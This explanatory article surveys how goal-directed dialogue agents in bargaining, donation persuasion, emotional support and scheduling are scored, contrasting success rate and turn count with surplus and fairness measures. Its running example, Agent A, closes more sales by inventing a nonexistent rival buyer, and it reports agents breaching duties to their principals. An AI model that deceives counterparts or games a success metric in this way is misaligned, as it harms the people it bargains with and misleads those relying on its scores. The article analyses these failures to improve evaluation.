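# Evaluating goal-directed dialogue agents beyond task success

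## What goal-directed dialogue agents do and what a score has to capture

A goal-directed dialogue agent is a program that holds a conversation to achieve a set result, such as selling a bicycle, winning a donation, fixing a meeting time or helping an upset person feel better. A search assistant that answers a question and then waits for the next one is not goal-directed, because the user decides where the conversation goes. In *Towards Human-centered Proactive Conversational Agents*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe this difference in terms of initiative. An ordinary system leaves all the initiative to the user, while a system with a conversational goal also steers the conversation.

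Researchers mostly grade these agents by their success rate, which is the share of conversations that reach the goal, and by the average number of turns they need. Both measures are easy to compute, but an agent can score well on either by lying or wearing people down. How much that matters depends on who is in the conversation and what they could lose.

A dialogue agent acts for a principal, which may be a person or an organisation, and talks to a counterpart. "Principal" comes from law and economics, where it describes the client of a lawyer or an estate agent. The law has long held that such agents owe their clients certain duties. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) checks negotiation records for breaches of five such duties: loyalty, obedience to the authority granted, confidentiality, candor and diligence. Across 17 open-weight language models, 48% of the agreements breached at least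 one duty, but an agreement rate would count those agreements as successes.

What an agent owes the counterpart is less settled. In *Claude's Constitution*, the AI company Anthropic asks its model Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. This is one company's standard for one family of models, but it is a sensible middle position, in which the agent owes the counterpart something, though less than it owes its principal.

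### Four tasks

Price negotiation is the most studied task. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) collected real advertisements from Craigslist and hired online workers to play buyer and seller. Both players saw the listing price, and the buyer also received a private target of 50, 70 or 90% of it. They chatted freely, and either could make an offer or quit. The resulting dataset, CraigslistBargain, contains 6,682 dialogues and is still in use. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on it in November 2026. In this task, the principal is whichever player the agent represents, and the counterpart is the other. The two share an interest in trading, but every dollar one gains on the price is a dollar the other loses.

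Agents already trade real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees. They closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, and no human stepped in once the market had opened. The company also ran parallel versions of the market with a mix of stronger and weaker models. A broken folding bike sold for $38 when the weaker model was selling it and $65 when the stronger one was, with the same buyer and seller both times.

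Persuasion resembles negotiation, but *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes them by their aims. Negotiation seeks an agreement from both sides, whereas persuasion tries to change one particular person's attitude and decision. The researchers paired online workers and asked one to persuade the other to give part of the payment for the task to the charity Save the Children. Each then privately entered a donation, and 54% of the people being persuaded gave something. When an agent is the persuader, the principal is the charity or whoever runs the campaign, and the counterpart is the donor, who pays and gets nothing material back.

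*Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classifies the donation task as distributive negotiation, in which the parties divide a fixed amount of value. That describes the money but little else about the task. A donor who is glad to have given has not lost in the way that a buyer who overpaid has, but one who gave the same amount out of guilt may well have. Wang and colleagues found that eliciting guilt was one of the emotional appeals their persuaders used.

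In emotional support, the agent talks with someone in distress, whom researchers call the seeker. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (2021) introduced the standard dataset, ESConv. Seekers first filled in a short survey about their problem and how strongly they felt. After every two messages from the human supporter, the system asked the seeker whether those messages had helped. Such a conversation has three stages, which *FiSMiness* (2025) lists as exploration, comforting and action. The supporter finds out what is wrong, consoles the seeker, and then discusses what they might do about it.

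Here the counterpart seems to be the principal as well, since the agent is there to help the seeker. A business usually provides the agent, however, and Anthropic accordingly treats both the business that deploys its model and the user as principals. A business may profit when users keep coming back, whether or not that is good for them. A person's wish for comfort tonight can also conflict with their ability to cope alone next month. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) criticises the developers of earlier supportive systems for optimising mainly for empathy and comfort, without evaluating whether a system encouraged passivity or a constant need for reassurance.

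The last task is everyday coordination, above all scheduling. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a standard test from 2026, an assistant manages the calendar of one person, the principal, while another person's agent asks for a meeting. That agent and the person it represents are together called the counterpart. Each side has a private score for every time slot, and the designers made one set of scores the inverse of the other, so the best slot for one side is the worst for the other. Booking any slot that is free on both calendars completes the task. The models Microsoft tested almost always booked the meeting, but usually at a worse time for their principal than they could have gotten.

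*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) builds that distinction into its score. The principal's best feasible slot scores 1, the slot the other side most prefers scores 0, and the rest fall in between. If the principal values three feasible slots at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the other side prefers the last, booking the middle one scores (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or one half.

The opposed preferences are a design choice, however. In *CalBench* (2026), several assistants with private calendars must cooperate to schedule meetings while disturbing existing plans as little as possible. Most offices probably lie somewhere between the two designs. An agent that always pushes for its own preferred slots would score well in the competitive design but make scheduling harder for the others in the cooperative one.

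### What each side stands to gain

Negotiation theory has precise terms for gains, which an invented example can illustrate. A seller will take no less than $60 for a used camera, and each buyer will pay at most $100.

Those two figures are reservation prices, the worst price each party would still accept. A party's reservation price depends on its BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"), which is what it gets if the talks fail. The seller's BATNA is whatever she would otherwise do with the camera, and that alternative is worth $60 to her. The zone of possible agreement is the set of deals that leave every party better off than walking away, which here means any price between $60 and $100.

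Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, give the formal version. Let u_i be the value of a deal to party i, and b_i the value of that party's BATNA. The party's surplus is what the deal adds:

s_i = u_i − b_i

Its pie share is its surplus divided by the surplus of all parties together:

p_i = s_i / Σ s_j

The share is defined only when that total is above zero. Suppose the camera sells for $95. The seller's alternative was worth $60, so her surplus is $35. The camera is worth $100 to the buyer, who would otherwise have gained nothing, so his surplus is $5. The pie is $40, of which the seller gets 87.5% and the buyer 12.5%. At $80, each would have a surplus of $20 and a share of 50%. The pie is $40 at any price in the zone, so haggling over the price only changes the shares. When a deal has several terms, such as the salary and start date in a job offer, the two sides can also make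 the pie bigger by each giving way on what it cares about less.

Sometimes the zone is empty. If the seller had wanted at least $110, no price would have suited both sides, and the right outcome would have been no sale. An agent that made a sale anyway would have harmed someone, possibly its own principal. Liu made the zone empty in a tenth of the test scenarios, where an agent's only faithful choice is to walk away.

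Negotiators keep their reservation prices private because a counterparty can exploit that information. Liu tested a simple rule-based agent that captured on average 0.70 of the surplus available to it. When Liu added one sentence to the agent's messages stating its principal's limit, the captured surplus fell to zero. This is a worst case, because the counterparty followed a script that fully exploits any such disclosure, which is harsher than the behaviour of today's language models.

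The same secrecy complicates scoring a conversation, because the formulas require numbers that the data may not contain. CraigslistBargain records a listing price and a buyer's target, but a target is what a party hopes for, not the worst it would accept. He and colleagues assumed that the seller's limit was 70% of the listing price and the buyer's was the listing price itself. *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) uses the same rule.

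One of their dialogues shows how much the result depends on such choices. A television listed at $275, with a buyer's target of $192, sold for $225. Under the assumed limits of $192.50 for the seller and $275 for the buyer, the seller gained $32.50 and the buyer $50, so both did well. But He and colleagues also trained agents on a utility scale whose zero is halfway between the listing price and the target, at $233.50. On that scale the buyer scores about +0.2 and the seller about −0.2, which makes the buyer the winner and the seller the loser. Neither calculation includes the seller's offer of free delivery.

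Negotiation terms are harder to apply to other kinds of dialogue. A prospective donor's BATNA is easy to state (she keeps her money), but nobody has a price for what she gains by giving. For emotional support, researchers use proxy measures, which stand in for what they care about but can't easily measure. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) adds two ratings from 0 to 4, one for the improvement in the seeker's emotions and one for the feasibility of the seeker's plan of action, and divides the sum by eight.

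### Where the numbers come from

Chen and colleagues scored 15,678 conversations across bargaining, donation, emotional support and a broader set of social situations. Few research groups could pay people to take part in that many. As in much of the field, the other party was a simulated user, played by a language model or program. Its character comes largely from written instructions. In the donation task of *UP-NRPA* (2026), the model is given a persona and told to pretend that it knows little about Save the Children and has little initial wish to give, and to donate if it finds the persuader convincing.

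A second language model, called an LLM judge, often scores the conversation against written criteria. Zhu and colleagues use LLM judges to detect lies and to rate a negotiator's reputation.

Scores also serve as training signals. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out behaviour, receives a numerical reward and shifts toward behaviour that earns higher rewards. From one design, He and colleagues trained three different negotiators: one to maximise its own utility, one to equalise the two parties' outcomes and one to keep the conversation going as long as possible.

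### Two agents, one camera

Now suppose the camera's owner can choose between two selling agents, again with invented numbers. Agent A closes 9 talks out of 10, at $95, in 4 turns on average, by telling each buyer about a rival buyer who does not exist. Agent B closes 8 out of 10, at $80, in 7 turns on average, and everything it tells the buyers is true.

A scores better than the other agent on both success rate and average turns. A full evaluation would have to cover five questions about the two agents.

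1. Did the agent reach the goal? A did so more often, if the goal is a sale. The owner may have had something narrower in mind, such as a sale that she would not be ashamed of.
2. Who gained? Both agents left their buyers better off than no deal would have. A's buyers kept $5 of a $40 pie, and B's kept $20.
3. By what means? A's price rests on a false statement, and a buyer who knew the truth might have held out for less. Deng and colleagues observe that the usual negotiation task places no restriction on strategies, so an agent can do what A did and stay within the rules.
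4. What does the counterpart think of the agent? A's buyers may go home perfectly content, as long as the lie holds. Contentment is weak evidence of a good deal in any case: in Anthropic's office market, people rated the fairness of deals almost identically whether a stronger or a weaker model had acted for them, although the weaker one got them worse prices.
5. What follows later? One of A's buyers may find out about the rival who never existed and demand a refund, or warn a friend. One of B's may come back for a lens.

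## Success rate and turn count: how they are computed and what they reward

Researchers were already scoring conversations by success and length in the 1990s, when they compared two spoken systems that gave out Italian train times. One repeated each detail and asked the caller to confirm it. The other carried on and left the caller to object if it had misheard. The first system completed more requests correctly, but its conversations were about twice as long, and the researchers could not tell whether success or length mattered more.

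Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed letting users settle such questions. Their formula for a system's performance is

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

The term κ (kappa) is task success. The evaluator lists the facts that the caller and the system have to exchange, such as the departure city, and checks how many come through correctly. Some would match by luck, so κ corrects for that:

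κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of facts that match, and P(E) is the share expected to match by chance. In the paper's made-up data, the cautious system gets 79.5% of the facts right and the quick one gets 59%. With 7.9% expected by chance, κ is 0.777 for the cautious system and 0.555 for the quick one.

Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number of repairs after a misunderstanding. N puts the measures on a common scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Users rate how satisfied they are, and a linear regression finds the weights α and wᵢ that best predict those ratings. If users hardly mind the extra utterances that confirmations add, the weight on the number of utterances comes out small.

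Later evaluations kept task success and dialogue length but dropped most of PARADISE's other components. According to the 2021 review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, sophisticated chatbots were too complex for PARADISE to assess well, and researchers were using it much less. The usual scores today don't correct for chance or count repairs, and users don't decide how much a long conversation matters.

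The tasks changed as well. When a caller wants the evening train to Milan and the system finds it, both have succeeded. But a buyer and a seller who are haggling have conflicting interests, so success has to be defined for a particular party, and the standard scores define it for the agent.

### The eight-turn test

Much current work follows a protocol from Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*. Their system, PPDPP, uses a small model to pick a strategy at each turn, such as asking a question or proposing a counter price, and ChatGPT puts the strategy into words. ChatGPT also serves as both the simulated user and the LLM judge. The conversation stops when the judge decides the agent has reached its goal, or after eight turns.

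The success rate at turn t is the share of conversations that have reached the goal by that turn, and the headline figure uses turn eight. Average turns measures speed. For bargaining, Deng and colleagues recognised that merely reaching a deal is no success, since a buyer can always get one by paying the asking price. They therefore added the sale-to-list ratio:

SL% = (deal price − seller's target) / (buyer's target − seller's target)

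The agent plays the buyer, and the seller's target is the listing price. A ratio of 0 means the agent paid the full listing price, and 1 means it got its target price. For the television listed at $275 and sold for $225, with a buyer's target of $192, the ratio is (225 − 275) / (192 − 275), or about 0.60. A negotiation that ends without a deal scores 0, the same as paying the full listing price.

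*METRO* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still uses these three scores and the eight-turn limit for bargaining, and the first two scores for the donation task. Its results show that the scores can rank methods differently. In simulated bargaining, the paper's own method closed the most deals, 57.5%, with a sale-to-list ratio of 0.189. An older method, ICL-AIF, closed 32.5% but had a ratio of 0.231. In the donation task, ICL-AIF was the fastest of the eight methods, at 3.89 turns, but had the lowest success rate, 61.5%.

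### How a model decides that a conversation succeeded

In bargaining, the judge has a fairly easy job. Deng and colleagues ask it whether the two sides have reached a deal and, if so, at what price. Emotional support has no such event to look for. There the judge answers the question "Has the patient's issue been solved?" by choosing one of four replies, each with a number attached:

- the patient feels worse: −1.0
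- the patient feels the same: −0.5
- the patient feels better: 0.5
- the issue has been solved: 1.0

Because a model's answers vary, the researchers ask it ten times and average the scores, with a threshold of 0.5 for success. Nine replies of "better" and one of "solved" average 0.55, which counts as a success. Ten replies of "better" average exactly 0.5, which is a success under the definition in the paper's main text but not under the one in the appendix, which requires a score above 0.5. The "success rate" in emotional support is therefore closer to the share of simulated patients who seem to feel better by the end than to the share whose problems are solved, and it relies on a model whose verdicts may be unreliable.

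Evaluators can also score persuasion dialogues by assigning numbers to responses. One mapping for donation dialogues gives −1.0 if the prospective donor refuses, −0.5 for a neutral response, 0.1 for a positive response without a commitment, and 1.0 for agreeing to donate. Evaluators can convert these values into a yes-or-no verdict or average them directly to get a "soft" success rate.

The soft rate keeps some information that the plain rate loses. Suppose two persuaders each win over 60% of the people they talk to. If everyone else leaves the first persuader with a positive impression, that persuader's soft rate is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. If everyone else refuses the second outright, the soft rate is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. The plain rate is 60% for both. The soft rate still gives the same score to someone who agrees gladly and someone who agrees just to end the conversation. A simulated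 donor who agrees also doesn't have to give any money, unlike the paid workers in the original donation experiment.

### Scoring the two camera sellers

Agent A, which invents a rival buyer, beats the truthful Agent B on both standard metrics. It closes 90% of its negotiations, compared with 80% for Agent B, and takes 4 turns instead of 7.

A lower turn limit could make B look even worse. If the evaluator cut conversations off after five turns instead of eight, most of B's sales would count as failures, even though B had behaved the same way up to that point.

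Neither score measures how well the buyers do. A sale at any price between $60 and $100 counts as a success, whether the buyer keeps $5 of the $40 pie, as A's buyers do, or $20, as B's do. The sale-to-list ratio accounts for price, but only from the seller's side, and it rises as the buyer does worse. Measuring how the two sides divide the gains requires a different kind of formula.

### Equal deal rates, unequal deals

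Even an owner who cares nothing for the buyers has reason to distrust the success rate, because it doesn't show how well the agent does for her. The best evidence comes from TERMS-Bench, a test introduced in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Each of 13 language models went through the same 1,800 price negotiations. Twelve were strong models of the time, and the older, weaker GPT-4o-mini served as a reference point.

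The counterpart in TERMS-Bench is a program with known rules. Each episode gives it a reservation price, a degree of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive), all hidden from the agent. Formulas determine what it offers, what it accepts and when it walks away. A language model only puts those decisions into words and cannot change them. When two language models bargain with each other, a good result may just mean that the opponent was weak. Using a program with known rules avoids this problem and lets the evaluator know exactly how much surplus the agent could have won.

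In 1,200 of the episodes a deal is possible. For these, Zhang and colleagues compute surplus efficiency, which is the agent's surplus divided by the width of the zone of possible agreement, averaged over all the episodes. A talk without a deal counts as zero. The score splits neatly in two:

surplus efficiency = agreement rate × average share of the surplus when there is a deal

The table gives some of the results, along with those of a simple rule-based agent that moves 30% of the remaining distance to its reservation price with each offer.

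| Agent | Agreement rate | Share of surplus per deal | Surplus efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| Rule conceding 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |

Doubao closed more of the possible deals than any other model but ranked twelfth of 13 on surplus efficiency, while GLM-5.1 ranked twelfth on deals closed and second on surplus efficiency. The simple rule matched the best agreement rate even though it doesn't understand anything said to it.

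GLM-5.1's lower agreement rate at least partly reflects its bargaining style. It closed every possible deal as a buyer but only 90.2% as a seller. Nearly all the models won a larger share per deal as sellers while closing slightly fewer deals, which suggests that they held out for better prices and sometimes lost the sale. The success rate falls with each lost sale but does not reflect the better prices in the deals that closed.

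Zhang and colleagues also measured the gap in money, using 192 scenarios in which the agent is a merchant with costs to cover. Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 and the best simple rule earned $48,776, although both walked away equally often. When the researchers reran 11 of the models with price histories for 831 Amazon products instead of invented prices, the rankings stayed largely the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

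Agent B would also score lower than Agent A on surplus efficiency. A closes 90% of its negotiations and takes 87.5% of the surplus, which gives 0.79. B closes 80% and takes half, which gives 0.40. A's lead is larger than it is on success rate because surplus efficiency properly measures the owner's gain, and A's lie produces that gain.

### The price of a turn

Counting turns makes sense when the user just wants a train time. In a negotiation or a conversation about someone's troubles, though, extra turns may be useful. An agent selling a camera will look slower if it asks what the buyer needs the camera for, explains a scratch on the lens or suggests the buyer wait a day before deciding.

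Deng and colleagues built the preference for speed into their training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every turn that ends without reaching the goal. In bargaining, the final reward is the sale-to-list ratio, so the penalty can be converted to dollars. The two targets for the television were $83 apart, so one more turn of haggling is worthwhile only if it lowers the price by more than a tenth of that, or $8.30. In emotional support, another question about what happened lowers the reward by a tenth of what a completely solved problem earns. Under PARADISE, the penalty would have depended on how much users minded the extra turn, but here the designers chose the number.

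There is some evidence that fast agents miss things. In emotional support, PPDPP had the highest success rate and the lowest average turns. Human annotators preferred its responses overall to those of a slightly slower system, Ask-an-Expert, and preferred its suggestions by a wide margin. On comforting, though, PPDPP won 14% of the comparisons and lost 27%. In TERMS-Bench, the three models with the highest surplus efficiency also negotiated longest, while GPT-4o-mini finished much earlier and had the lowest efficiency. This is only a correlation, and a weak agent could also prolong a negotiation without benefit. But ranking these models by speed would have put GPT-4o-mini near the top.

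When time costs money, the evaluator can charge for it directly. In one version of their test, Zhang and colleagues gave each agent a cash balance and deducted a fixed amount for every round of negotiation. GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the agents that negotiated for the most rounds, but the better prices they got more than covered the deductions. Both were among the five agents that never went bankrupt and finished with between $380 and $443.

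### Deals that the agent should refuse

A plain success rate counts walking away as a failure even when the zone of possible agreement is empty. If the camera's owner wanted at least $110, for example, the zone would be empty, but an agent that sold at $95 would still get full credit.

In a third of the TERMS-Bench episodes, the agent should not make a deal. Zhang and colleagues score these episodes separately by the false agreement rate, the share that end in a deal anyway. Twelve of the 13 models never made such a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one in 0.17% of cases, or one episode in 600.

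This is a fairly easy test, however. The programmed counterpart never offers or accepts a price beyond its own limit, so a bad deal can happen only if the agent breaks the limit in its instructions. An agent also gets the same perfect score whether it recognises that no deal is possible and leaves or keeps haggling until the counterpart walks away. When no deal was possible, the share of negotiations that the agent itself ended ranged from 6% to 100% across models. In the rest, the counterpart usually walked away first.

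Bad deals were easier to make in the merchant scenarios, where profit depends on resale value, delivery costs and overheads. GPT-4o-mini lost money on 32.6% of the deals it closed there. It also walked away from 66% of the scenarios, so it was both too careless and too cautious. A success rate would have penalised it for walking away and rewarded it for closing deals that lost money.

### Which conversations count

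A success rate depends heavily on which episodes are in the denominator. A third of the 1,800 episodes in TERMS-Bench have no acceptable price, so even a perfect agent would close only 66.7% of the total. Gemini 3.1 Pro closed 66.4% of all episodes and 99.7% of those where a deal was possible.

Failed talks raise a similar problem for the sale-to-list ratio. Deng and colleagues count them as zero, which gives PPDPP a score of 0.338 and DialoGPT, an older dialogue model, 0.201. But PPDPP closed 61.2% of its talks and DialoGPT only 32.5%. Dividing each ratio by the deal rate gives the average for completed deals alone, and there DialoGPT leads with 0.62 to PPDPP's 0.55. A buyer who needs a sofa by Friday should probably prefer PPDPP, but one who can easily try another seller might do better with DialoGPT, which closes less often but pays less when it does.

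Counting failure as zero also treats walking away as no better than paying the full asking price. If another seller has the same sofa for less, walking away is better, but it still scores zero.

Average turn count is even more sensitive to how it is computed. Suppose one agent succeeds in 5 dialogues out of 10, taking 3 turns each time, and another succeeds in 9 out of 10, taking 5. The first agent is faster if only successful dialogues count. If failed dialogues are also included, at the full eight turns each, the second agent is faster, averaging 5.3 turns to the first agent's 5.5.

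It isn't always clear which method produced a published figure. In the bargaining results of Yang and colleagues, PPDPP succeeds in 25% of talks and averages 5.62 turns. Under their protocol, a talk runs until the agent reaches its goal or the eight turns are up. If the 75% of talks that failed had each counted as eight turns, the average would have been above 6. The researchers seem to have left failed talks out of the average, or else some of those talks ended early.

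When abandoned conversations are counted at their actual length, an agent rude enough to make people leave after two turns lowers its average turn count and appears more efficient. To catch this, an evaluator has to record how each conversation ended. TERMS-Bench records whether the agent accepted, the counterpart accepted, the agent rejected, the counterpart walked away, or time ran out. A success rate omits most of these distinctions.

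### The case for the simple scores

Despite their many faults, researchers still rely on success rate and average turns, partly because both are easy to measure. Counting turns takes no judgement, and a success rate needs one verdict per conversation. Surplus efficiency requires both sides' reservation prices, which an evaluator can set in a simulation but will rarely know for real people.

Success rate and turn count are also hard to dispute, at least when success is a recorded event. In TERMS-Bench, an agent closes a deal by issuing a formal "accept", and the price is recorded. People can disagree about whether the price was fair and still agree that a sale took place. This advantage mostly disappears in emotional support, where success depends on one model's assessment of another model's simulated emotional state.

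A low success rate is also informative. GPT-4o-mini missed nearly half of the possible deals, and the success rate alone was enough to reveal the problem. The rate stops being useful for comparing agents once nearly all of them score above 95%, as the strong models did here. It still belongs in the calculation, because an agent that negotiates excellent terms but rarely closes a deal is of little use to its principal.

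Lastly, a shared score lets researchers compare methods. Yang and colleagues could compare theirs with seven others because all of them can run on the same tasks with the same turn limit. Comparisons between papers are much less reliable. PPDPP reached a deal in 61.2% of its bargaining talks in the original study, but in 25% when Yang and colleagues tested it on the same dataset with the same eight-turn limit.

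## Who gains: measuring the efficiency and fairness of an outcome

A deal can fall short in two ways. The parties may miss gains that both could have had, or one party may take nearly all the gains.

In some contracts, separate terms control the two. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine language models bargain over a supply contract with two numbers in it, a quantity q and a total payment T. The seller makes each unit for 30. The buyer resells units at 60, but can sell no more than customers want, which is an uncertain amount D. The expected profits are

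buyer's profit = 60 · E[min(D, q)] − T

seller's profit = T − 30q

where E[min(D, q)] is the number of units the buyer expects to sell. When we add the two profits, T cancels out. The quantity therefore sets the size of the pie, and the payment only divides it. If demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, the best order is 80 units, which earns the two firms about 2,161 between them. An order of 60 units earns about 1,795, and no payment can recover the difference.

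The models captured 95.4% of the best possible joint profit. The flagship models of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba scored similarly, at 98.2%, 99.8% and 98.7%. The division of the profit varied far more. When models from the same company bargained with each other, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI, 50% for Google and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. A firm that looked only at joint profit would see little difference between the three flagships and might choose Qwen3-Max to handle sales, even though it kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller against the other companies' flagships.

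### How much value the parties created

A deal is Pareto efficient if no other possible deal would make one party better off without making another worse off. Every camera price between $60 and $100 is efficient, because any change in price that helps one side hurts the other. Pareto efficiency only tests for waste, so a very lopsided deal, such as a price of $99.99, can pass. The total surplus is the amount of value a deal creates.

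A deal can waste value once it has more than one term. Suppose a café and a bakery have agreed on the price of bread but not on the delivery time or the length of the contract. The café wants delivery at 6 a.m. and a one-year contract, while the bakery wants 8 a.m. and three years. The café values getting its preferred delivery time at $30 a week, and the bakery values getting its own at $10. For contract length, the café's value is $10 a week and the bakery's is $30. Terms in between are worth proportionally less.

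If the café and the bakery meet halfway on both issues, at 7 a.m. and two years, each gains $15 + $5 = $20 a week. If the café gets its early delivery and the bakery its long contract, each gains $30. Both deals split the gains equally, but the compromise leaves the two sides with $20 a week less in total. An evaluator who measured only the distance from an equal split would give both deals the same top score.

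Long negotiations can also be wasteful, so Liang and Xu computed a second version of efficiency that shrinks the profits with every extra round of talks. Qwen3-Max, which took the most rounds, dropped from 98.7% to 50.8%, and the older Gemini-2.5-Flash scored highest, at 79.3%. A round takes these models seconds, so they treat the second version as a stress test, not an estimate of what delay costs a real firm.

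### How they divided it

The simplest measure of division is the distance from an equal split. Chatterjee, Miller and Parepally (2024), in *AgreeMate*, turn it into a score that is 1 at the midpoint between the two sides' prices and falls to 0 at either end. With the camera's reservation prices, the formula is

fairness = 1 − 2 · |p − 80| / 40

Agent A's price of $95 scores 0.25, and Agent B's price of $80 scores 1. Inside the zone of possible agreement, the score is twice the smaller of the two parties' pie shares.

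AgreeMate uses target prices because it draws on CraigslistBargain. A deal can easily fall outside the range between the two targets, which makes the fairness score negative. Passive buyers paired with passive sellers averaged −0.50, although AgreeMate describes 0 as maximally unfair. The score has a lower bound of 0 only when the ends of the range are reservation prices.

Another option is to look only at the gain of whoever did worst, which is $5 at $95 and $20 at $80.

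The Nash product multiplies the two surpluses. At $95 it is 35 × 5 = 175, and at $80 it is 20 × 20 = 400. The deal with the highest product is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash derived in 1950 from a few conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. Unlike adding, multiplying doesn't require the two sides' gains to be in a common unit. If the café counted its gains in cents, every product would be 100 times larger and the same deal would still come first.

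Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative in 1975. A party's maximum gain is the most it could gain if the other party got no more than its BATNA. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient deal that gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum gains. In the camera sale, both maximums are $40, so this solution is also $80.

Envy-freeness suits a different problem, dividing a set of items. A division is envy-free if neither party would rather have the other's share. Suppose Ana values a tent at 8 and a stove at 2, while Ben values them at 6 and 4. Giving Ana the tent and Ben the stove yields the highest total, 12, but Ben envies Ana. Swapping the items makes Ana envious instead. Throwing both away would leave nobody envious, so researchers who use this measure also need to report total value.

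| Measure | Camera at $95 | Camera at $80 | What the evaluator has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | efficient | efficient | How each party ranks the possible deals |
| Total surplus | $40 | $40 | Each party's gain over its BATNA, in a common unit |
| Midpoint fairness score | 0.25 | 1 | Both reservation prices |
| Worst-off party's gain | $5 | $20 | Each party's gain over its BATNA, in a common unit |
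| Nash product | 175 | 400 | Each party's gain over its BATNA, in any unit |
| Smaller fraction of a party's best possible gain (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | 12.5% | 50% | Each party's gain and its best possible gain, in any unit |
| Envy-freeness | not applicable | not applicable | What each party thinks both shares are worth |

### When the measures disagree

For the camera, every measure of division favours $80, but small changes to the examples are enough to separate them.

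Suppose early delivery is worth $50 a week to the café instead of $30. Trading one term for the other then gives the café $50 and the bakery $30. That deal has both the highest total, $80, and the highest Nash product, 1,500. Maximising the worst-off party's gain would instead mean moving the delivery to 6:40, where each side gains about $33 and the total is about $67. Compared with the first deal, the café gains almost $17 less and the bakery a little over $3 more.

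If the café and the bakery can pay each other, they don't have to choose between equality and total value. The café keeps its 6 a.m. delivery and pays the bakery an extra $10 a week, and each ends up with $40. This conflict is therefore sharpest where nobody can pay compensation, such as when colleagues schedule a meeting.

A price cap can make the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ. If the marketplace lets nobody charge more than $85 for a used camera, the seller can gain at most $25, while the buyer can still gain up to $40. The Nash solution stays at $80, because the cap rules out only prices where the product of the two gains is lower. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum gain, so the seller's surplus s has to satisfy s/25 = (40 − s)/40, which makes it about $15.38 and the price about $75.38. An evaluator who reports the distance to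 just one of these solutions is taking a position, perhaps unknowingly, on whether the seller should get less because of a cap that would still allow an $80 sale.

### What the measures reveal about current agents

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) measured how much value a deal wasted separately from how the two sides divided the value, using a simulated car purchase. The buyer and the seller, both played by Qwen3-235B, had to agree on ten terms, including price, colour and warranty. The researchers drew new private preferences for both sides in each trial. Because they knew these preferences, they could compute the Nash solution and the Pareto frontier, which is the set of all efficient deals. They also rescaled each side's utility so that 0 was its walk-away point and 1 was its ideal contract.

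When neither side knew the other's priorities, deals lay on average 0.084 from the frontier and 0.240 from the Nash solution. When both sides received a ranked summary of what the other wanted, deals were less wasteful, and the distance to the frontier fell to 0.053. They were not noticeably more balanced, since the distance to the Nash solution fell only to 0.228, a change smaller than the standard error. Buyers averaged 0.725 on the rescaled utility and sellers 0.440.

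When the buyer and seller wanted different options on terms such as the model or the interior, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior got almost nothing in return, because the average price differed by less than $1,000 from when the buyer gave way. The final price was much more closely related to the first price mentioned than to how much either side cared about price.

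When only the seller learned the other side's priorities, its own utility fell by 0.044 and the buyer's rose by 0.069. The researchers then made both agents write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they would ask for in return. This had no measurable effect on waste, but the share of informed talks that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

However, the distance to the Nash solution depends on where each side's walk-away point is set. Cosentino and colleagues set it at the worst contract that side was allowed to sign, so almost any deal counts as a gain. This choice is debatable, because a real seller with another customer waiting would have a better alternative, which would shift the Nash solution in the seller's favour.

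How an agent divides items also depends on whom it bargains with. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025) studied agents that split a set of items which each side valued differently. They modeled the choice of agent as a meta-game in which each player picks an agent to send, and looked for equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no player would gain by sending a different agent. They evaluated the agents in this setting by regret (the amount a player loses by sending a given agent instead of the best available one), welfare (the total value to both sides) and envy-freeness.

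The evaluation compared nine language model variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and agents following simple rules. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best balance of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. The method remains more useful than the ranking because an agent can look efficient and fair with accommodating partners and still lose badly to a stubborn one.

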